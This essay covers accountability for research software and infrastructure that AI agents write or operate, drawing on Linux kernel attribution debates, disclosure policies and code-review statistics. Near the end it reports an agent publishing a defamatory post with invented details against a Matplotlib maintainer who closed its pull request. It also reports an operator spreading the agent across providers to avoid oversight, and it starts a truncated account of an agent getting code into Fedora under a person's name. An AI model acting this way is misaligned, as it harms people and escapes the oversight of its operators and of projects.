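# Accountability when AI agents build and operate research infrastructure

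## Research tools built by AI agents, and what it means to answer for them

Research infrastructure is the software, data services and computing systems that several researchers or groups rely on for their results. Examples include a program that many laboratories use to check gene-sequencing data, the control system of an X-ray facility, and a web service that supplies cleaned survey data. AI agents now write and run parts of this infrastructure. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions, such as editing code or running jobs, with little step-by-step direction. When a shared tool goes wrong, somebody normally has to explain what happened and fix it, but it is harder to say who that should be when an agent helped build or run the tool.

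A faulty shared tool also tends to cause harm far from its source. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) describes science as a supply chain in which findings flow into software, software into papers, and papers into the next generation of tools. Thousands of analyses can depend on one neglected library that none of them mention. Published papers are a poor guide to these dependencies. Of 90 biology articles in a 2016 study that Mockus reviews, only 65% mentioned any software, and readers could recover the exact version in just 5% of cases.

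### How a change reaches its users

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of their changes. Each saved change is a commit, which records the altered lines, the time and a name. Someone who wants to change a shared project usually opens a pull request, a proposed change to be reviewed before it is merged (added) into the main version. A maintainer is a person with authority to accept such changes and publish releases.

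A dependency is software that other software needs in order to work, so a fault in it can spread to everything built on it. A pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw data into results, with each program using the previous one's output. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests through which one program obtains data or services from another. A researcher's script can use an API to fetch a percentage from a survey database every night without anyone looking at the figure.

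*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) begins with an ordinary case. Someone assigns an agent an issue (a written bug report or request). The agent edits a working copy of the code, saves the edit as a commit under its own name, and submits a pull request. A developer looks over the change and merges it, and the change later fails in use. Who was responsible for catching the fault, and what record exists of whether anyone tried?

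Besides the developer, the operator, the provider and downstream users all have a stake in that question. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent to work and gave it its access. The provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model behind it. Downstream users are the people whose work depends on the tool, most of whom will never have seen the pull request.

### Agents at work in 2026

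By April 2026, agents were making more than 320,000 commits a month in public repositories, according to Mockus's summary of a census by Khosravani and Mockus. In projects that had adopted agents, the agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% within one quarter. The census covers all kinds of software and gives no figure for research tools, for which individual systems are better evidence.

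RustQC is a research tool written by AI agents. Biologists use RNA sequencing to measure which genes are active in a sample, and a widely used pipeline, nf-core/rnaseq, runs 15 separate programs to check the quality of the data. In *Introducing RustQC* (2026), Phil Ewels of the bioinformatics company Seqera recounts asking a coding agent to rewrite one of those programs in Rust, a programming language Ewels had never written in. By the end of the first weekend, a working draft covered all 15. The original programs take over 15 hours on a large human dataset, partly because each one reads the same large file from the start. RustQC reads it once and finishes in about 15 minutes. Three days into the work, Rob Patro, who wrote several well-known sequencing tools, independently published an account of a similar rewrite, as Ewels notes in *rewrites.bio* (2026).

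According to Seqera's *AI & Provenance*, agents wrote nearly all of the code, and Anthropic's model Claude also drove most of the architectural decisions and wrote tests. People guided the agents, decided how to validate the tool, and reviewed results, outputs and documentation, but the document doesn't list reading the code among their tasks. Ewels explains that this seemed unnecessary because the original programs supplied reference outputs, so confirming that the new outputs matched was enough. Doing so took weeks, and at times Ewels had to persuade the model that a remaining difference mattered.

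This is a reasonable way to check a rewrite, but it covers only the cases that were compared. Seqera acknowledges that the benchmarks focus on human data and that nobody has formally validated RustQC on other organisms or some other sequencing platforms. Ewels nonetheless describes swapping the tool in as carrying "zero risk to scientific conclusions", which is more than those tests can support. nf-core, the community that maintains the pipeline, has been more careful. It added RustQC as an optional replacement, labels the option experimental, and advises users to try it on pilot data first (nf-core, 2026). In one two-week period, 1,679 people copied the pipeline's repository, but they are only potential users of RustQC because it is off by default. Seqera does not officially support the tool.

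Agents also operate equipment. The Advanced Photon Source, a US government facility in Illinois, uses a particle accelerator to supply X-rays to many experimental stations, called beamlines. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a session at one beamline in which a scientist asked, in ordinary language, for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary in the sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, fitted a straight line to it, worked out the centre and issued a single scan command. At the accelerator, an agent searched two years of archived data to count how often each beam position monitor had failed, which gave engineers a list of the worst units to repair. Besides reading data, an agent runs an existing routine that measures the quality of the electron beam.

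A bad scan wastes one group's time, but every beamline depends on the accelerator, whose control system has a few million channels and no natural internal boundaries. Du and colleagues therefore keep most of the agents' access there read-only and allow changes only on approved channels, within set limits. Other facilities instead run the agent under a person's identity, as in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), where each agent action uses the user's own.

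Such caution appears to be common. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) cite a study of agents in production, which found that most ran only a handful of steps before a human intervened. They also argue that the hard part of autonomous science is now verifying a candidate discovery rather than producing one. RustQC is a good example, since it took a weekend to write and weeks to check.

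### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition can be tested, and it is narrower than common usage, which covers anything from honesty to good management. Bovens was writing about European Union officials, whose forums include parliaments, courts, auditors and journalists. For a research tool, the forum might be a journal editor, a funder, a university's integrity office, or the users who report a bug and expect a reply.

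The last element, possible consequences, is the disputed one. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of consequences separates being called to account from merely volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman without the power to punish may still obtain redress, and for some officials the penalty is bad publicity.

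Transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. A public software repository may preserve every commit an agent made, but the project is still unaccountable if nobody has the job of reviewing those commits or the standing to demand an answer.

Could the agent itself be the actor? Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, concludes that humans must remain accountable for whatever agents contribute. An agent will produce an explanation when questioned, but Mo points out that the explanation may not reflect how the agent reached its result, and that the agent has no career or reputation to lose by giving a bad one. An operator can withdraw an agent's access, but the operator then loses the service. Mo's conclusion leaves open which human should be accountable, and whether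 any of them had enough control to deserve the blame.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This principle works for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and, by providing an operating manual, in effect transfers control to the operator. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is.

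Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns during use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that teaches itself which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do so, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Such a case is a responsibility gap, meaning that no one had enough control over the machine's action to justly take responsibility for it. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may still be at fault for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers.

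Matthias's argument only partly fits an agent that writes software. The unpredictability carries over, since an operator cannot say in advance what code an agent will produce. But Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose stored information nobody can read off, with systems built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. A coding agent contains a neural network, yet it delivers explicit instructions that a person could read before they run. So the gap is inevitable for the Mars vehicle, but here it opens when nobody competent reads the code. Matthias dismisses expert checking as a general remedy because people want such machines precisely where experts are scarce, and Ewels, who could not have written the Rust code unaided, was in something like that position.

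In practice, people usually blame someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator instead protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, believing there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers soon reported that human error was chiefly to blame. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble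 with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their mistakes apart from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. She reads the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated Airbus, similarly. A few famous accidents make the pattern easy to recognise but cannot show how common it is.

In software, the nearest human is usually whoever approved the pull request. Whether that person is a crumple zone depends on how much control the approval gave them. A maintainer who had an afternoon to read forty lines in a familiar language had plenty of control, and it would be fair to blame them. The same maintainer, faced with a queue of long changes from an agent, may have had the power to refuse each one but no realistic way to judge them. Farrag and Saber call this a "responsibility vacuum", a term they borrow from Romanchuk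 and Bondar for when a decision is made but no one has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

### Four questions and an invented example

"Who is responsible?" combines several questions that can have different answers. One is who acted, a question of fact that a good record can settle. Another is who had a duty, before anything went wrong, to check. A third, which is Bovens's question, is who must explain, and the answer may be the head of a laboratory who never worked on the code. A fourth is who pays, which can include people who did nothing wrong. Matthias observes that when a remotely driven vehicle is lost on Mars through nobody's fault, society as a whole bears the loss.

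Suppose a research institute runs an API that cleans a health survey and returns the share of people who tested positive for a disease. An AI agent maintains the API. In this hypothetical survey, 1,200 of the 10,000 records are positive, so the API returns 12.0%. The agent then updates the cleaning code, and the new version drops every record that lacks a postcode and gives no warning.

| | Records | Positive | Share positive |
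|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12.0% |
| Dropped for lack of a postcode | 1,000 | 264 | 26.4% |
| Returned after the update | 9,000 | 936 | 10.4% |

The result fell from 12.0% to 10.4% because the people without postcodes were much more likely to be ill than the rest. If those 1,000 people had resembled the others, about 120 of them would have been positive, and dropping their records would have left the result near 12%. The error equals the share of records dropped multiplied by the difference in rates between the dropped and the kept: 0.10 × (26.4 − 10.4) = 1.6 percentage points. The API now misses more than a fifth of the positive cases, but the error is hard to notice because 10.4% looks as believable as 12.0%.

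Twist, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science*, distinguish loud failures, such as crashes, from silent ones, in which the work finishes but the result is wrong. They warn that a silent error can spread to papers, later models and decisions in medicine or policy. In the invented case, three research groups use the figure. One publishes it in a paper, another feeds it into a model of how the disease spreads, and the third uses it to advise a health authority on how many clinic places to fund.

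Several people and organisations might have to answer for that. The institute, as the operator, chose to give an agent this job, and one of its engineers set the agent's permissions. A maintainer had authority over what went into the code, whether or not anyone read this change. The provider supplied the agent. The survey team knew that some records had no postcode and may have known who those people were likely to be. Each of the three groups put its name to a conclusion based on a number it had not checked.

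## Recording whether a person or an agent wrote the code

An engineer explaining why the figure in the invented health survey fell from 12.0% to 10.4% would start with the commit that changed the cleaning code. Git, which most projects use to keep their history, stores two names in each commit: the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who added it to the repository. Git copies both names from settings that anyone can edit and doesn't check them, so an agent working on the engineer's laptop may leave the engineer's name on code the engineer has never read.

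A commit message can also end with trailers, lines with a label and a value, such as "Reviewed-by" followed by a name. Some agents add a trailer naming themselves, but not all do. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, sort agents by the traces they leave. OpenHands commits under its own account, Replit puts "Generated by Replit" in the message, and Aider adds its name in brackets after the developer's name. In data from December 2024, they found 28,909 projects with a settings file for the agent Cursor, but no commits marked as Cursor's. Whether a change looks like a person's work therefore depends partly on which product the person used.

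### A certificate that only a person can make

The best-known attempt to set rules for this comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs the world's largest supercomputers. Every contributor to the kernel must add a "Signed-off-by" trailer with their name and email address. By adding it, the contributor attests to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the project adopted in 2004 after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained code it owned.

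The contributor certifies that they wrote at least part of the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence permits the submission, or that they are passing on, unaltered, something another person has certified. They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own sign-offs, so the finished commit shows the route the change took.

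The certificate is about rights. Someone could sign off code full of mistakes without certifying anything false.

Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* reserves the certification for humans because software cannot hold a right to submit code and nobody can hold it responsible for a false statement. This applies even though an agent can easily print the line. The human does not have to use a legal name, as Blake (2026) conceded in a mailing-list discussion after first claiming the opposite.

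Levin (2025) circulated the first draft of the kernel's rule for agents in July 2025, in *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*. The draft listed the agent under "Co-developed-by", which was awkward because kernel convention requires a co-developer to sign off too. The final version used a new label, "Assisted-by". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decisions about the kernel, merged that version on 10 February 2026, according to the document's revision history.

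Under that version, an agent could prepare a change but could not add the sign-off. The human submitter had to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it met the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The Assisted-by line listed the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, but not everyday tools such as compilers and editors. The Assisted-by line in the message below is the documentation's example, but the fix and the person are invented.

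```
Fix memory leak when the sensor driver fails to load

Free the buffer before returning an error.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
```

Here Claude is the agent and claude-3-opus the model. Coccinelle finds and rewrites patterns in C code, and sparse checks it for certain kinds of error. The Assisted-by line helps establish who acted, and the sign-off identifies the person who must explain what was done.

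### How the kernel adopted the tag and then dropped it

Torvalds wanted the kernel documentation to avoid taking sides about AI. "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use," he wrote in a July 2026 post (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also argued that people who submit careless AI output will not label it, so the documentation "is for good actors" (quoted in Briefly, *Linus: Stop making issue of AI slop in kernel docs*).

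In *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, objected on 1 July to commit tags that name the AI model used. Brauner argued that if a model is just a tool, there is no obvious reason to name it, since developers don't record which editor they used. Brauner also complained that the tags had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and that most people outside the core group did not disclose their AI use anyway. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure requirement, but proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model.

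Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, the project could find the commits that model might have tainted. And if a model proved prone to some type of security flaw, developers could find the code that needed another look. Corbet did not predict whether either use would matter in practice.

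Other developers cared more about how much the model had done. One suggestion, which Pinchart (2026) quotes, was to add a short note after the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner answered that nobody could enforce this consistently, and that each part of the kernel should set its own rules. Jeff Layton wanted to remove the kernel-wide requirement altogether, and in his patch he described the data as "flawed at best" and its purpose as unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that the tag was already useful. He wanted to know when someone had used a model, so that he could review the patch accordingly, but he didn't care which model.

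On 22 July Corbet proposed Brauner's shorter line and asked whether it would satisfy a maintainer who had been deleting the tags before accepting patches. The line was in the documentation by September. This compromise kept Kroah-Hartman's signal but gave up both uses Corbet had listed, because nobody can look up one model's commits when every entry reads "LLM".

It lasted less than three months. In October Levin, who had drafted the original rule, proposed removing the tag. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had one, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it, so a maintainer could infer very little from a missing tag. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. By November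 the attribution section was gone from the published documentation, but the submitter's duties and the ban on sign-offs by agents remained.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, quotes a report that this information should instead go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of proposed changes. Reviewers can use the cover letter to decide how closely to read a patch, and the mailing list's archive keeps it. But it isn't part of the commit, so it is much less convenient for someone searching the code years later.

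LPAR also warns that companies will avoid the kernel's licence because nobody will be able to separate human work, which copyright protects, from AI output, which it may not protect. This warning is overstated, since the US guidance that LPAR cites lets people claim copyright in their own contributions, and people wrote most of the kernel before coding agents existed. But missing labels could make a dispute over newer code harder to settle.

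The current document requires a different kind of record. An agent that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any that are not trivial, state explicitly if it could not build or test its fix, and leave sending reports to a human. A warning that nobody has tested a fix is probably more useful to a reviewer than the name of a model.

### Disclosure, silence and bans elsewhere

The October 2025 policy of Fedora, a Linux distribution, requires contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from a tool, and recommends doing so with an Assisted-by trailer. Contributors don't need to disclose using AI to correct grammar. This threshold avoids many pointless notes, but contributors must judge for themselves what counts as significant.

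The Public Knowledge Project (PKP), which develops software for running scholarly journals, has a broader requirement. It asks contributors to disclose any use of generative AI in code, documentation or bug reports, with a brief note on what they used and how. They must also have reviewed, tested and understood what they submit. PKP is concerned about what it calls extractive contributions, which take more effort to review and integrate than they are worth. AI makes these easier to produce, and disclosure helps reviewers decide how to approach a submission.

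Some projects want contributors to disclose AI use but refuse to credit the tool. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, requires disclosure but forbids contributors to list AI as a co-author or add an Assisted-by trailer. The policy of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, rules out any credit that would suggest an AI tool owns part of the work. Maiolino (2026) quotes that policy with approval in the kernel debate, including its main demand that contributors be able to explain why they did things a particular way. Those who can't may lose the right to contribute.

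In 2025 QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, began declining contributions believed to contain AI-generated code. Contributors must certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's maintainers doubted that contributors could truthfully certify this for a model's output, because its legal status was unsettled. The Linux kernel project uses the same certificate but allows AI-generated code, leaving the submitter to make the judgement and bear the risk. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions, but gives no count.

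A ban on AI-written code depends on contributors' honesty as much as a disclosure rule does, because maintainers still have to guess where unlabelled code came from. When Linux kernel developers discussed a ban in 2025, Kees Cook called the idea "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", according to the Linux news site LWN.

AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that projects can copy, forbids notes about AI tools. Maintainers may automatically close a submission that discloses AI use, and may reject one on suspicion without proof. Agents may not make submissions. The template does not restrict what contributors do on their own machines, but they must affirm that they wrote the submission themselves and understand every part of it. It is unclear whether a person may submit code that an agent drafted for them privately if they have studied it until they can explain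 each line.

The idea behind the template, that a label shouldn't excuse work its submitter doesn't understand, is sensible. But the template gives contributors a reason to hide their use of agents and leaves later users with no record to search. That might be acceptable for a small hobby project, but it is a poor fit for a tool that hundreds of published analyses depend on.

### Publishing the prompts

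The most demanding proposal came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. On 18 June 2026, it announced its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* (FOSS is free and open-source software). The Conservancy calls full disclosure a moral imperative and asks contributors to record the system, its version and a short description of how it helped, in commit logs and in a machine-readable form. Brauner argued for the opposite within two weeks of the announcement.

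The Conservancy also recommends that contributors save their prompts, notes and other details of the exchange with the AI, and archive them "as if they are part of the Corresponding Source". The GNU General Public License uses this term for the material that a recipient needs to build, run and modify a program. Anyone who distributes the program under that licence must make this material available, so the recommendation would in effect treat prompts as source code. The Conservancy presents it as best practice and says explicitly that it is not a mandate.

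For the health survey, prompts could show whether the loss of 1,000 people came from the engineer's request or from the agent, which a trailer cannot show. If the engineer had typed "remove incomplete records", the loss would be largely the engineer's doing. If the engineer had asked for a faster cleaning step, the agent would have introduced the omission itself, and the question would become why nobody noticed.

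Kernel developers already do something similar with conventional tools. Hellwig (2026) notes that people who make a change with Coccinelle often put the script in the commit log, which can be "pretty useful". Anyone can rerun that script and compare the result. A prompt is weaker evidence because it may produce different code the next time, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The transcript of a long session may also contain unpublished data or patients' details that a laboratory could not release. The laboratory could keep the transcript private and show it to an investigator on request, but then the public could not check it.

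### How much a tag establishes

When a commit is tagged with an agent's name, the tag is usually right. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for the names of three agents and found 48,563 matching commits across 1,219 repositories. A manual inspection of 500 of them found no false matches.

A missing tag is much harder to interpret. In data up to October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits that bore some mark of the agent Claude Code. Most adoption studies search only for commits from the agent's own account, which would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. All of these commits declared the agent somewhere, so the gap reflects the narrowness of the search rather than secrecy.

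*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) comes closer to measuring undeclared use. Of 4,738 repositories containing settings for an AI agent, 1,346 (28%) had no commit that credited one. That figure could be too high as a guide to undeclared use, because some of those projects may have added the settings and never used the agent. It could also be too low, because a repository with one labelled commit and a thousand unlabelled ones would not be included in the 28%.

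Measuring the actual rate would require an independent way to tell which commits agents wrote. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect agents' commits that have no authorship signature. Until such detection is reliable, nobody can say whether the kernel's 10% represented most of its AI-assisted work or a small part.

Some contributors who don't disclose an agent's help aren't deliberately hiding it. In Corbet's experience, one of the main reasons people break the kernel's rules is that they don't know them. Software can help. In May 2026 Nering changed the coding agent Crush to write its Assisted-by lines in the kernel's format so that users wouldn't have to remember it, though they can still delete the line.

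A cryptographic signature might make the record harder to falsify. In April 2026 Blake proposed an optional "Acted-By" trailer backed by a signature over the project's files, but withdrew it. Kernel developers send changes by email, and maintainers often apply them to a newer version of the code than the one the contributor started from. The files then no longer match, so the signature fails. Even a valid signature would prove only that someone with a certain key had signed those files, and an agent could still have written all of them.

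A tag also leaves out how carefully anyone read the code. Two commits can have identical Assisted-by lines even if the author rewrote every line of one and the other went straight from the agent to the repository. Konstantin Ryabitsev's variant, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", gives more detail about what the model did but still doesn't describe what the person did.

The main argument for tags is that they help find related faults. During the 2025 discussion, Dan Williams argued that the author who signed off was to blame, and that kernel developers had long debugged tool-related problems without recording tool versions. Rostedt (2025) replied that the purpose was not to assign blame, but that a tag could reveal the connection if several developers used the same agent and similar bugs appeared in their code.

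Williams is right about who must answer for a change, but Rostedt's argument is stronger for research software. If the institute discovered that one version of a model tends to write code that drops incomplete records without warning, it would want to recheck everything that version had written, in the survey API and every other pipeline. If each commit named the model, the institute could find that code with a quick search instead of rereading all its code. Even incomplete tags would help it decide where to look first, as long as it didn't assume they covered everything the model had written.

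### What research-software metrics leave out

Funders and institutions often judge research software by signs of activity, such as how many people contribute and how regularly they commit. Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, reviewed 49 works on such measures and found that they generally assume a human author. The usual commit data do not include the model, the prompt, the tools, or the level of human review. Software citation formats could hold some of this information, but nobody has yet standardized the necessary additions. Rules that require authors to disclose AI use in a paper do not supply this information for the code, because the disclosure stays with the manuscript.

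As a result, a project could look better staffed than it is. A tool with a single overworked maintainer might look healthy because an agent steadily commits code in that person's name. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues anticipate this problem based on known weaknesses in the measures, but they have not shown that it is already widespread. They suggest reading commit counts alongside evidence of review, such as the number of comments on each pull request and the share of changes that a human approved.

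They also want provenance attached to individual commits and files. A general statement like Seqera's for RustQC describes the whole program, but a biologist tracing one wrong number needs the history of the lines that produced it. Software could record the model and the prompt automatically. The level of human review is harder to capture, because a repository can record when someone clicked "approve" but not whether that person read the code.

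## Reviewing agents' changes in open-source projects

The reviewer of a pull request is usually a maintainer or another experienced contributor. The reviewer reads the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes, and tries to work out whether the change does what the submitter claims and whether it will break anything else. The reviewer can then approve the change, ask for revisions, or close the request without merging it.

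Much of code review is conversation. If an engineer had written the health-survey update, a reviewer might have asked why the new code skipped records without a postcode, and the engineer would either have given a reason or discovered a mistake. Reviewers also consider who submitted the change. They check patches less closely when the submitter has ten years of good work behind them, and that person would risk their reputation by abusing the trust. An agent can answer questions too, but as Mo pointed out, its explanations are unreliable and it has no reputation at stake.

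Even when people wrote nearly all code, review caught fewer bugs than many programmers assumed. In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird classified 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14% concerned defects, while more were about making the code cleaner. But in 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied three projects, including the scientific imaging toolkits VTK and ITK, and found that poorly reviewed components had more defects after release. This is a correlation, and poor review may not have caused the defects, because a component that nobody understands well may both lack reviewers and contain more bugs.

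### How often maintainers accept agents' changes

Most research on agents' pull requests starts from *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 of them from 116,211 GitHub repositories. Researchers usually work with a subset from projects that at least 100 users have starred, a rough sign of popularity. As *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains, the dataset identifies agents by their accounts, labels and commit metadata, so it misses undeclared use. OpenAI's Codex made 21,799 of the subset's 33,596 pull requests, or 65%, and Claude Code made 459, so figures pooled across agents mostly describe Codex. The data also don't show whether a person asked for a particular pull request or an agent made it unprompted, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026).

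Maintainers accept most of the changes that agents submit. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 agent pull requests that had been decided in projects with at least 500 stars, and maintainers had merged 6,774 of them (61%). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) included only closed requests on which someone other than the creator had commented, and found acceptance rates of 61.6% for Devin, 68.0% for GitHub Copilot and 74.5% for Cursor. Devin's data begin in December 2024 and the other two in May 2025, so timing may explain part of the difference. Bug fixes seem to be accepted less often, and *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46.41% for them.

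*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which maintainers of popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests created with Claude Code to human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects, and the agent's were still accepted less often. The difference therefore can't be explained by weaker programmers using agents more, though people may give agents different tasks, such as chores they would otherwise have skipped.

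A rejected pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code. When Ehsani and colleagues labelled agents' rejected pull requests by hand, the most common causes were reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates of other work, and failed builds or tests. Hindi and colleagues found that functional failures dominated among rejected requests with review comments, but most rejected requests had no comment on any line of code.

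### Who does the reviewing

Open-source projects merge many changes without human review, and agents seem to have made this old habit only slightly worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests without human review, compared with 30.5% of people's.

Pull requests from people and from agents differ more in who reviews them. A person's pull request usually brings a second person into the discussion, whereas the only person who reviews an agent's is most often its operator. That review is independent if the agent counts as the author, but not if the operator does, because the operator is then checking their own work. The second view seems more accurate for errors that begin with the request. An engineer who had told an agent to "remove incomplete records" would see nothing odd in a diff that did exactly that.

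Agents' changes also move through review several times faster, with less discussion per line, although the gap is narrowing.

AI tools now do much of the reviewing as well. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' requests had some recorded review, a slightly higher share than for people's requests. The table shows who did the reviews.

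| Reviewers | Agents' reviewed pull requests | People's reviewed pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| AI tools and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

People took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' changes and 47% of the reviews of people's changes (the sum of the last two rows), a smaller gap than the bottom row alone suggests. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise describes humans steering the agent instead of independently reviewing what it submitted.

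These figures imply that only about 30% of the agents' pull requests had any recorded human review (71% of 42%). This looks much worse than the result in *3100 Opinions*, but that study averages across projects, so a few projects that merge thousands of unread changes barely affect its average. Neither study can detect when a maintainer reads every line of a change and merges it without commenting.

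### After the merge

Faster review with less discussion would matter less if the code caused few problems later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a matched group of human ones, made between December 2024 and July 2025. Maintainers later reverted, or undid, 6.1% of Codex's changes, about half the human rate. Across the five agents combined, the odds that a change contained a "security smell", a pattern such as a password written into the code, were 37% lower than for human changes. The agents differed from one another, so neither result supports the claim that agents generally write better code.

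These numbers are somewhat reassuring. Matching makes the human group comparable on the characteristics the researchers measured, but Codex may still have received easier jobs. People revert a change only when they notice a fault, so counting reverts can't detect silent errors like the one in the survey API. The data are also well over a year old, and today's agents are much more capable and submit far more code for people to read.

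### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, the standard Python library for drawing charts, which has about 130 million downloads a month. After a surge of poor submissions from coding agents, they began to require that a person be involved in any new code and be able to show that they understood it. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change intended to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he closed the request and considered doing so routine.

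The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to act online with little supervision. It searched the internet for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post attacking him by name. The post accused him of prejudice against AI, blamed his decision on insecurity, and said he was protecting "his little fiefdom". Some of its details were invented. A second post listed lessons from the episode, one of which was to fight back.

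Shambaugh later gave a further reason for closing the request. He had found and measured the possible speed-up himself and written it up as a task for newcomers, which took longer than making the change would have. He wanted to give a beginner some practice and a way into the community, and an agent could get neither from it. The maintainers then decided that the improvement was too fragile and too machine-specific to merge, whoever submitted it.

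The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The technology site Ars Technica also covered the story, but its article included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site took the article down and admitted the error.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after several days, and Shambaugh published the explanation on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent's instructions were to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator supervised it day to day with short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when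 it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He supports the first explanation by noting that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. But only the operator has the full logs, and nobody can verify the operator's account.

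Who should answer for the attack does not depend heavily on those odds. By the operator's own account, the operator gave the agent its access, told it not to ask before replying to people, and left it running for six days after the post appeared. Those choices are enough to owe Shambaugh an explanation. He got one, but the operator was anonymous and so faced no consequences. In Bovens's terms, the operator volunteered information but was never called to account. The agent's GitHub account is no longer active, and Shambaugh has asked GitHub to preserve it as a record.

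### The agent that argued its way into an installer

Three months later an agent got further, this time under a real contributor's name. On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to the contributor and copied the project's development and testing mailing lists. He had been going through the history of the contributor's account and believed an agent was behind the activity.

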